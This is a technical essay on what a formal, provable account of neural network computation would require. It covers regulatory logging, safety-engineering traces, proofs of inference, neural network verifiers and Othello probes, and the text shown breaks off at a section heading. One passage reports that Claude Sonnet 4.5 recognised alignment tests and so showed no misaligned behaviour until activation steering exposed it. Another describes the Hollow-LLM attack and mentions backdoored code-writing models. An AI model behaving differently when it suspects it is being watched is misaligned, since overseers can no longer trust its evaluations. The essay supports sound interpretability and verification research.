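# Formal traceability of neural network computation: what it would require and whether mechanistic methods can provide it

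## What a formal account of a network's computation requires

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a score for each kind of object. A language model takes a text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. People design the general form of the function, but an automatic training procedure sets its adjustable numbers, called weights, by changing them a little at a time so that the outputs on example data improve. Large language models have billions of weights. An engineer can look up every weight and record every multiplication and addition the network performs, and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer or predict what it will do with an input nobody has tried.

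Formal traceability would close that gap with a formal account, meaning a description of how the network computes its outputs, together with a proved statement of where and how closely the description holds. It is not yet known whether anyone can produce such accounts for networks of practical size, and part of the difficulty is deciding what would count as one.

### The parts of a network

The smallest part of a neural network is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. An activation is any number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes internally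 on a given input.

Most current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, describe the design as a set of components that read from and write to a shared channel. For each token in the text there is a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector in two steps:

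h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The first step is attention, which moves information between tokens. An attention head compares a vector from one position with vectors from the others, turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to one, and mixes in content from the other positions in those proportions. The second step is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix of weights, applies ReLU or a similar function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. If we ignore a rescaling operation between the steps, the vector after the last layer equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP steps. A final operation turns this vector into probabilities for the next token. One complete run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass.

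Mechanistic interpretability studies how these parts produce a network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues contrast it with behavioural work, which examines only inputs and outputs from a finite test set. Much of the field looks for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour. One well-known circuit consists of two attention heads that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in its input.

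### Logs, requirements and mechanisms

"Traceability" already has two established uses, in regulation and in safety engineering, and neither means an account of a network's computation.

In regulation, traceability means keeping logs. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, to ensure "a level of traceability of the functioning" of the system, in the wording of the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs are meant to help people spot risky situations and monitor the system once it is in use. For remote biometric identification, they must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. These requirements do not apply yet, because a regulation that entered into force in July 2026 pushed back the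 high-risk deadlines, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The deadlines are now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those that fall under EU product rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reports that current logging practice covers inputs, outputs, timestamps, calls to other software, model versions and errors. The paper argues that this is too little, since many serious failures come from how people delegate to a system and oversee it. That may well be right, but logging more about the human side would still not record the computation between input and output. An investigator could learn that a face-matching system returned a false match at 14:02 against a certain database, but not what in the two images led to it.

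Safety engineers use "trace" to mean a link between a piece of software and the requirement that justifies it. The simplest trace is a comment above a function giving the number of a requirement (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018, *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*). Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, such links form a chain. Engineers refine high-level requirements into low-level ones, which must be precise enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Engineers can follow the links in both directions to find code with no requirement behind it, which may do something nobody wanted, and requirements with no code, which have probably been forgotten.

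For a neural network, the low-level requirements in the middle of the chain are missing. Engineers use networks for functions they do not know how to decompose, such as finding pedestrians in a video image. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that if engineers could write the low-level requirements, they could write the program. Engineers also cannot attach a requirement directly to the weights, because people cannot read them, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They add that test coverage, which measures how much of an ordinary program the tests have run, does not work well for networks. Every input uses all of a network's neurons to some extent, so a single test case can reach 100 percent coverage and tell engineers almost nothing. Europe's aviation safety agency initially excludes machine learning from components at the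 two most critical assurance levels.

Aravantinos and Diehl proposed substitutes for the missing links. They replaced low-level requirements with the training data, the architecture and the learning configuration, which together determine the trained network. They also inserted a "domain coverage model" between the high-level requirement and the data. This model splits a vague phrase like "urban context" into one-way streets, roundabouts and so on, so that each training image has a stated reason for being included. Because engineers develop networks by trial and error, Aravantinos and Diehl also proposed linking every version to the previous one and to a measurement showing that it is better.

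In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues built something close to the data part of this for a system that reads airport signs. They wrote requirements for the images (three named airports, rain, snow and fog, distances from 10 to 16 metres), tagged the image files to match, and used software to follow the links between requirements and images in both directions. They also ran two networks with different designs side by side and blocked the output whenever the two disagreed by more than a set amount. Both measures are sensible, but neither requires knowing how the networks recognise a sign. The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected Aravantinos and Diehl's paper in 2019. One reviewer, whose review they printed in an appendix, objected that their coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. The same objection applies to any link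 that stops at the training data.

A further kind of traceability, an account of the computation itself, would repair the chain. If an engineer could prove that a certain group of components estimates the distance to a pedestrian, a requirement about distance could be traced to those components.

### Exact records and untested inputs

A formal account of a network's computation requires more than an execution trace, which is the complete record of the numbers the network computes on one input. Any computer that runs the network can store a trace, and the trace contains no approximation or interpretation. A very small network shows why it is not enough.

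Take two ReLU units and add their outputs:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For the input 3, the trace of f is ReLU(3) = 3, ReLU(−3) = 0, and a sum of 3. For −7, it is ReLU(−7) = 0, ReLU(7) = 7, and a sum of 7. These traces suggest that f computes the absolute value |x|, and two cases prove it. If x is zero or positive, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is 0, so the sum is x, which equals |x|. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is −x, so the sum is −x, which also equals |x|. These cases cover every real number, so the proof also applies to inputs that have not been traced.

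Now add a third unit:

g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 5·ReLU(x − 100)

The new unit outputs zero for every x ≤ 100, so g(x) equals |x| on that range. If someone tested ten million values between minus a million and 100, every one would match. But at x = 101, the output is 101 + 5·1 = 106.

The execution traces of all ten million tests correctly record a zero for the third unit, but they do not show whether the unit is zero on every input or only on those tested. Anyone can determine this from the weights, specifically the numbers 5 and 100, because the network has only three units. Barez and colleagues make the same general point about behavioural tests, which can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

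A transformer allows a slightly better account than a raw list of numbers, because its residual stream is a sum and a researcher can calculate how much each component added to it. Like the list, this breakdown is exact but holds only for one input. Each component's output depends nonlinearly on the outputs of earlier components, so the contributions change from one text to the next.

### Six requirements

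No single agreed definition of a formal account exists, nor of the understanding it is supposed to deliver. Leo Gao, who argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* for trying to understand networks completely, concedes that there is no watertight definition of "full understanding". Ayonrinde and Jaburi approach the matter as philosophers of science and ask for explanations that are causal, mechanistic and falsifiable, with a measure of how well an explanation fits the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a purely numerical criterion. A working standard can draw on all of these. It has six requirements:

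1. The account states its domain, the set of inputs over which it is meant to hold.
2. It gives a bound on how far account and network can disagree, valid for every input in the domain.
3. Its intermediate steps match steps the network itself takes.
4. It is shorter than testing every input.
5. It comes with a proof that a machine can check.
6. Its terms connect to a requirement or to a concept people use.

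The domain and the bound only make sense together. "g computes the absolute value" is false over all numbers. It is true without any error for x up to 100. For x up to 120 it is true with an error of at most 100, since the third unit can contribute up to 5 × 20, and someone who can tolerate an error of 1 may extend the domain to 100.2 and no further. Ladner and Althoff's definition has the same shape. They consider a simpler network that stands in for one layer of a language model, and count the two as δ-equivalent over a set of activations if

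‖MLP(h) − stand-in(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in the set,

which means that no single entry of the two output vectors differs by more than δ. How small δ has to be they leave open. The important words are "for every". Researchers usually check faithfulness, the closeness of an explanation to what the real network does, by measuring an average error on ordinary inputs, and an average over a sample is compatible with a very large error somewhere else. Verifiers, programs that prove or refute a statement about a network's outputs over a whole domain, exist to supply the missing kind of claim.

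Two functions can produce the same outputs by different mechanisms. The function k(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − x also equals |x| for every x, as the same two cases show, but it computes this value differently from f. If the input is x = 3 and the output of the unit ReLU(x) is replaced with zero, f gives 0 and k gives −3. Researchers call this kind of replacement patching, and causal abstraction, a theory of what it means for a network to carry out a given program, builds on it. A proof that f and k have the same outputs is valid but does not capture this difference.

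The account must be short, because otherwise the weights themselves would qualify. They describe the network exactly, on all inputs, using its own steps. A complete table of inputs and outputs would also satisfy much of the list if the domain were small enough to tabulate. The domain of language is too large, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 different inputs of ten tokens. The two-case proof for f replaces some four billion separate checks if x is an ordinary 32-bit number. It is hard to keep proofs this short for larger networks, because each ReLU is either on or off. A network with n ReLUs therefore has up to 2^n cases, which is more than a billion for thirty units. A shorter proof has to use some regularity in the network. This is the idea behind compact proofs, which prove something about a network's behaviour and are much shorter than running it on every input.

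The proof must be machine-checkable partly because an argument about millions of weights has too many steps for a human referee, whereas a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules. Checking also forces people to state details they would otherwise skip. For example, proofs usually concern real numbers, but computers round. The difference is harmless for f, because one of the two terms is always zero, so adding them never requires rounding. A proof about a network that adds thousands of products must address rounding separately.

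The last and least formal requirement is that the account use terms that let people judge whether the network does what they wanted. "The output of the first unit plus the output of the second" is an exact and very short account of f, but it doesn't help them judge this. "The distance of x from zero" does, because an engineer can compare it with a requirement, such as that an alarm must show the size of a deviation whatever its direction. By that standard, f passes and g fails above 100. But a proof can only connect a network to a written definition. It can show that a component responds to whatever a specification calls a pedestrian, but somebody still has to judge whether the specification describes pedestrians. The right words may also not exist for some parts of a network. Barez and colleagues allow for units of information that a network uses consistently but that have no natural human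 description.

### From one token to a whole text

All of this concerns a single forward pass, but generating text usually takes many. After each pass, software picks a token from the network's output probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, and the input to every pass after the first includes tokens the model generated earlier.

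An exact account of a single pass would also hold for a whole generated answer. If the account matches the network on every text that could arise along the way, and both pick tokens by the same rule, they agree on the first token, so they have the same input for the second, and so on to the end. An approximate account lacks this guarantee. Once it and the network pick different tokens, they continue from different texts, and an error bound for one pass does not limit how far apart those texts end up. Small error rates also compound. If an account predicts the chosen token correctly 99.9 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets a 1,000-token answer entirely right is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent.

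Barez and colleagues observe that most current techniques for finding circuits explain why the model produced one specific token, and that it remains difficult to summarise the computation behind behaviour spread over many tokens. When a model also searches the web or runs programs, the domain of a formal account has to include whatever those tools might return.

### How much guarantee is enough

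Researchers disagree about whether interpretability needs guarantees this strong. Those who think it does point to the claims that safety researchers want to make, such as "this component is never active on these inputs" or "this repair changes nothing else within these limits". These are universal statements, which sampling cannot establish over a domain larger than the sample. Proponents want exact statements about particular mechanisms over bounded domains. They do not usually ask for a proof that a chatbot will never do harm, because nobody has a formal definition of harm and the space of possible inputs is far too large. Barez and colleagues partly support this view. They list verifying that a capability is absent and giving guarantees beyond the tested inputs among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. According to a 2023 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal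 of interpretability research, statements about the behaviour of small enough circuits become questions of mathematical reasoning, but such statements are much smaller in scope than the behaviour of the whole model.

The best-known statement of the opposing view is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), in which the company's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. The team found that near-complete understanding was still far out of reach. The obstacles it named include persistent approximation errors and self-repair, in which other parts of a network make up for a component that researchers have disabled. The team now prefers to judge methods by their results on concrete tasks.

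Its leading example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 percent, largely because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference in activations between one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. This fixed a broken evaluation, even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, calls the aim of reverse-engineering a model to be sure it contains no deception "pretty narrow". He told 80,000 Hours that he wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence.

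The Sonnet case is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful, but it is no evidence that a failure is absent. Google DeepMind describes the correction as partial, so 8 percent is what the tests showed after one intervention, and there is no reason to treat it as an upper limit. It also says that a core difficulty of such work is verifying that a change in behaviour is not a side effect of the intervention. These limits are acceptable to a developer who wants to know whether a problem exists and roughly how often it appears, but not to a certifier who has to rule out a failure within stated conditions.

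Gao is somewhere between the two camps. He wants full understanding, which he compares to using a debugger instead of scattering print statements through code, but he expects to reach it through increasingly strict experimental measures, without requiring proof at each stage. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures now available, so researchers use weaker ones.

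A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal is attainable even for one question at a time, arguing that a perfect answer requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the network would invalidate it. The third unit in g is such a structure. The argument is correct, and it is why the domain belongs in the standard. The third unit makes it false that g computes the absolute value of every number. To prove the claim for numbers up to 100, one has to show that the unit stays at zero there, which it does because x − 100 ≤ 0 whenever x ≤ 100. In a trained transformer, the same claim needs an argument for every component that could become active somewhere in the domain.

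## Proofs about a network that leave its mechanism unexplained

Two kinds of proof about neural networks already work on systems that people use. Cryptographic proofs of inference show that a particular network produced a particular answer. Verifiers prove that a network's outputs stay within limits for every input in a domain. Neither kind of proof requires knowing how the network works, so they are a good test of how many of the six requirements can be met without that knowledge.

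### Proving which model answered

Someone who sends a prompt to a hosted language model cannot tell which model replied. The provider may have passed the request to a cheaper model, or an attacker may have altered the text on its way back. Outside evaluators likewise cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. A signed receipt does not help, because the provider is the party under suspicion. Clients also cannot check the reply by rerunning a commercial model, because they do not have its weights.

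Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a cryptographic prototype called FlashProve. It produces a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly. The proof reveals nothing about the secret numbers involved. The provider proves that it holds a valid execution trace without showing the trace to the client.

The provider first publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the weights. In practice nobody can find a second set of weights with the same fingerprint, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights. When a request comes in, the provider runs the model, and the proving software turns the steps of the run into equations. A ReLU unit with input x and output y, for instance, can become three conditions:

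y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y·(y − x) = 0

If x is −7, only y = 0 satisfies all three. If x is 3, only y = 3 does.

Checking every equation would take as long as running the model, so the client's software checks random combinations of them. Matrix multiplication shows why this is enough. Suppose the provider claims that C is the product of two large matrices A and B. The client can pick a random vector r and compare C·r with A·(B·r). Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes far less computation than multiplying two matrices, and if C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Modern proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind. With hash functions, they fix the provider's trace before the provider learns the random choices, so the provider cannot tailor a false trace to them.

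Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. The costs below come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | about 39 minutes, once per roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving | about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU |
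| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, 21 on one |
| Proving compared with ordinary running | about 72 times the GPU time, 94 at the heaviest load |

The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number, but only when it proves 24 requests together. For a single request, the rate drops to about 17 tokens per second, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. Proving an hour of ordinary GPU work still takes about three days of GPU time.

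### What a proof of inference leaves out

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, which rules out most long documents and most work by AI agents. It also hides the model's weights but not its architecture. A more basic limitation is that it proves a computation in whole numbers, while providers serve models with floating-point numbers (rounded decimals). *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the two versions diverge on long texts and wherever two candidate tokens are almost equally likely. An honest provider would then be unable to prove the answer it gave. The paper also reports that in another proof system, the whole-number version of the model agreed with 32-bit floating-point arithmetic on only about 85 percent of its top-ranked tokens.

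The objection is sound, although Song has a competing system to promote. That system proves the floating-point computation, with an allowance for rounding, and reduces the work by checking only a random sample of the steps. Sampling weakens the guarantee, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every request and still pass. This is tolerable if the concern is that a provider will secretly swap in a much smaller model, since nearly every step would then be wrong. Even with sampling, proving an answer from a model with 0.6 billion weights took about 103 times as long as generating it, and Song plans to limit the overhead by proving about one response in a hundred.

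Anthropic's team also used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol does not accept false claims. Pogorelec notes that the system now has three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code) and that the team does not promise they agree. Somebody has to read the Lean statements by hand to check whether they do. The program that generates the protocol's proofs has not been verified in Lean, but this matters less, because a faulty proof should fail the check.

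If all these problems were solved, a provider could commit to g, the three-unit network that computes |x| up to 100 and something else above it, and prove that g outputs 106 for the input 101. The proof would be valid, but the client could not learn from it that g is supposed to compute the absolute value, that 106 is therefore a mistake, or what g outputs for 102. The provider could also prove the outputs of a language model that somebody had secretly trained to insert security holes into code, as long as the provider had committed to that model.

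A published attack exploits the gap between proving a computation and knowing what it consists of. If the architecture is public and the weights are secret, a provider can commit to a nominally huge network in which most weights are zero or follow a simple pattern, then run it with little compute. Song describes this "Hollow-LLM" attack as a reason to hide the architecture and rely on a fingerprint of the official model. A client who receives a valid proof from a hollow network can correctly conclude that the committed weights produced the answer, but does not learn that most of them are zero or patterned.

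### Aircraft collision avoidance and Reluplex

Verifiers can cover inputs that nobody has run, which a proof of inference cannot. An early success was the verification of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the right advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes, which was too large for the hardware on board. They then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in about three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers that describe the encounter (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

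In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that could prove, for example, that one of these networks always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of on and off. To avoid listing them all, Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It ignores the ReLUs at first, then repairs those whose outputs don't match their inputs. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only for units that it has to repair repeatedly.

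Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every case would also give a fast method for thousands of famously hard problems in scheduling, logic and design. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Take a formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and ask whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Let each variable be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and write "not c" as 1 − c. The clause becomes

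1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which equals 1 if the three terms add up to at least 1, and is smaller otherwise. A network that adds up all the clauses can therefore reach the number of clauses only if every one of them is satisfied. One loophole remains, since setting every variable to one half would satisfy any clause of three terms. Extra units close it. For a small number ε, the sum ReLU(ε − a) + ReLU(a − 1 + ε) equals ε only when a is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that can decide whether the network reaches these output values has solved the puzzle.

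This result concerns the worst case, such as a network constructed to encode a logic problem. A trained network is not constructed that way, and many of its units are always on or always off within a small enough input domain. Verifiers depend on finding those units with little computation.

### Bounds and splits on a network with two units

The usual way to bound a network's output is bound propagation, which passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Take f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, and let x range over [−1, 1]. Then −x also lies in [−1, 1]. Each ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so each output lies in [0, 1], and the sum lies in [0, 2].

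The upper limit of 2 is valid but too high, because |x| never exceeds 1 on this domain. The interval calculation ignores that both units receive the same x, so it allows both to output 1 at once, which cannot happen. If the requirement were f(x) ≤ 1.5, this bound could neither prove nor disprove it.

Splitting the domain at zero repairs the loss:

- For x in [0, 1], −x is never positive, so the second unit outputs 0 and the sum lies in [0, 1].
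- For x in [−1, 0], the first unit outputs 0 and the sum again lies in [0, 1].

Together the cases prove f(x) ≤ 1, and 1 is the true maximum. The hand proof that f computes |x| uses the same two cases, but here a program found them without anyone having to suspect an absolute value.

The same interval arithmetic is enough to prove that the third unit of g never switches on for x in [−1, 100], because its input, x − 100, lies in [−101, 0]. The proof fails if the domain is extended to 101. A verifier checking whether g(x) ≤ 101 could then return the counterexample x = 101, which ten million tests below 100 had missed.

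### How α,β-CROWN tightens the bounds

Splitting doubles the work each time, so a good verifier tries to get better bounds first. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition, replaces intervals with straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU can be anywhere in [−1, 1], the line (z + 1)/2 never falls below ReLU(z) on that range. Applying this to both units of f gives

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

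The x terms cancel because the formula, unlike an interval, records where each number came from. The program gets the exact maximum without a split.

Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays at or below ReLU(z), so any such line can serve as a lower bound. With slopes α₁ and α₂ for the two units, the bound is f(x) ≥ (α₁ − α₂)x. Slopes of 1 and 0 give f(x) ≥ x, which over this domain guarantees only that f is at least −1. Equal slopes give f(x) ≥ 0, which is exact. The α in the program's name refers to a search for good slopes by gradient ascent, which improves them in small steps, much as training improves weights.

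In larger networks some splits remain unavoidable, and β handles those. A split on the input is easy because the program can shrink the input range. A split on a hidden unit usually cuts the input domain at an angle, so shrinking the range can't express it. β-CROWN includes the condition in the bound calculation instead. Suppose the program is on the branch x ≥ 0, where f(x) = x, but its calculation still covers all of [−1, 1]. The minimum of x over that range is −1, which is a poor lower bound because f is never negative on the branch. β-CROWN subtracts βx for some β ≥ 0. On the branch, x − βx is never larger than x, so its minimum over [−1, 1] is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1 that minimum is 0, the correct minimum of f on the branch.

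The whole procedure is called branch and bound. The program computes bounds, discards every branch where they already prove the property, splits the others and repeats. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists further refinements, including constraints that rule out impossible combinations of units and a new technique that more than halved the running time on some control problems.

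### What verifiers can handle

In the competition, each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for running out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer. Of the seven tools in the final ranking, α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The organisers scale the score on each set of problems to the best tool's result, so α,β-CROWN's first place does not show what share of the problems it solved.

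The networks vary enormously in size, and the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. These are some of the problem sets that Kaulen and colleagues describe:

| Task | Weights | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| Classifying small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
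| Generating road images at a set distance | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The road-image networks are large, but only five numbers vary, within small ranges. For VGG16, some properties allow a single pixel to change and others allow all 150,528 input values to change. Far fewer units switch on and off across a domain this narrow than across the full range of photographs.

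Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies together quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines bound a product less tightly than a ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team supplied a set of problems using two vision transformers. It deliberately made them shallow and narrow, one with two layers and the other with three, and each with three attention heads. It also replaced the usual rescaling operation with one that is easier to verify. Llama 4 Maverick has roughly five million times as many weights as these networks, which sort about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly into ten categories.

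For these transformers, the property is that the label stays the same if no colour value in an image changes by more than 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. This allows up to 3^3,072 different images around each photograph, a number with more than 1,400 digits. No test could cover them all, so a proof is an achievement. But each proof covers only the images around one photograph. The next photograph needs another proof, and an image of the same object from a new angle is far from the images covered by either proof.

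Some tools in the field give less than a proof. SobolBox, which came seventh, samples inputs and can report that a property holds with "high confidence". Its developer describes this as unsound. For larger networks, NNV has an optional mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### When the computer rounds

A proof about real numbers can be correct and still fail for the program that runs. Here is a network of two ReLUs, one after the other:

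r(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000)

In exact arithmetic, r(x) = x whenever x is zero or positive, so it is easy to prove that r(x) is at least 0.5 for every x between 0.5 and 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, r(x) is 0 for all these values. Floating-point numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding x to 100 million leaves it unchanged, and the subtraction then gives zero.

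Trained networks rarely contain constants like these, although an attacker could add them to fool a verifier. The usual danger is that thousands of small rounding errors add up to more than the margin by which a property holds. The verifier also rounds, so if it computes an upper bound of 0.9999999 when the exact bound is 1.0000001, it may wrongly report a proof that the value stays below 1. The remedy is to round every upper bound up and every lower bound down, and to add an allowance for the network's own rounding. PyRAT's developers say that their tool stays sound under floating-point arithmetic, but a proof that assumes exact arithmetic does not automatically have this guarantee.

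The order of operations also matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. Software that runs large models may add the same numbers in a different order from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how language models give varying answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where they always choose the most probable token. A sound proof therefore has to fix the order or cover every order that could occur.

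The competition ran into a version of this problem when some tools submitted counterexamples whose stated outputs differed from what the standard software computed for the same inputs. The organisers ignored the stated outputs and ran the networks themselves. Rounding is also why Song needs an allowance for each operation. For now, the evidence that honest runs always stay within that allowance is that it caused no false alarms in about 1.85 million blocks of honest computation. Nobody has yet checked the mathematics behind the allowance by machine.

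### Judged by the six requirements

A proof of inference covers a single request, the smallest possible domain. It is exact for the whole-number version of the model. It follows the network's own steps, but only because it encodes all of them, and the client sees none. It is the better of the two at machine checking. A client with an ordinary CPU can check a computation by a 400-billion-weight model in seconds, subject to standard cryptographic assumptions and a negligible chance of error. But the proof shows nothing about other inputs, so every new request needs a new one, and the only requirement it addresses is that the right model answered. That could still matter a great deal, because if anyone ever produces a formal account of a commercial model, regulators will need some way to confirm that the model in service is the one the account describes.

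Verifiers do much better on the domain and bound requirements, which execution traces fail. A verifier that finishes has also covered infinitely many inputs with a finite number of cases. It is less clear whether verifiers meet the machine-checking requirement. A counterexample is easy to confirm, but the competition's rules accept a verdict that a property holds unless a rival produces a valid counterexample, so that verdict is only as reliable as the large program that produced it.

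People can make sense of a verified property only if they can make sense of the inputs it describes. A pilot can judge the rule "If an intruder is near and approaching from the left, turn right" because the network's five inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For a network that takes in pixels, nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so engineers instead verify the network's behaviour on small neighbourhoods of particular photographs.

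Verifiers fail the requirement that an account's steps match the network's, because any verdict about the outputs of f also holds for k(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − x, which computes |x| by different steps. The branches of a long verification record which units were on or off, but a list of a million such cases explains about as much as the weights do. A verifier can help here only if someone first proposes a claim about mechanism for it to check, such as that a circuit or a replacement network matches the original.

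## Probes for the board state in a network that plays Othello

Researchers often use probes to find claims about a network's mechanism that are worth checking. A probe is a small model trained to predict some piece of information from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's promises and its many weaknesses. A small network trained on the board game Othello has become a standard test case for probing, because anyone can work out the right answers from the rules of the game.

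### Training a probe

To train a probe, researchers run the network on many inputs and save the activation vector h from one layer. They label each vector with the fact the probe should predict, such as whether a certain square is black, white or empty. A linear probe multiplies h by a matrix W with one row per possible label and picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts W to make these picks match the labels, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on inputs they left out of training. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with a layer of ReLUs between two matrices.

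High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in a form that this kind of probe can extract, but not that the network uses it. For example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|. Its two activations are (3, 0) for the input 3 and (0, 3) for the input −3. A probe that subtracts the second activation from the first recovers x, so it reads the sign of x with 100 percent accuracy. Swapping the two activations while f is running reverses the sign that the probe reads but does not change the output.

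Probing alone can therefore show only that the information is present. Showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention such as patching, and showing that it computes the information by a known procedure requires an account of the steps.

### The first Othello probes

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show its current colour.

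In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT only on such lists, taken from 20 million games of random legal moves, with no information about the board, colours or rules. The network has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, a residual stream of 512 numbers and about 25 million weights, which was small even in 2022. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, down from 93.29 percent before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a copy trained without the games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

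Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20 percent of squares at every layer. Nonlinear probes were wrong on 1.7 percent at the best layer, compared with about 26 percent when the network had random weights. The team concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a linear probe works if it classifies pieces as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, rather than as black or white. The change in labels raised accuracy at the best layer from about 75 percent to 99.6 percent.

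A little algebra explains the jump. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m·t = 1. If the activations contain m and t, a linear probe can compute a·m + b·t + c for any constants a, b and c. To detect black, this score must be positive for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But the two scores in each pair add up to 2c, so 2c would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t. So the 2022 probes were probably doing part of the computation that their accuracy seemed to reveal in the network.

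If errors on the 64 squares were independent, a probe with 99.6 percent accuracy per square would get the whole board right only about 77 percent of the time (0.996^64).

### Editing the board

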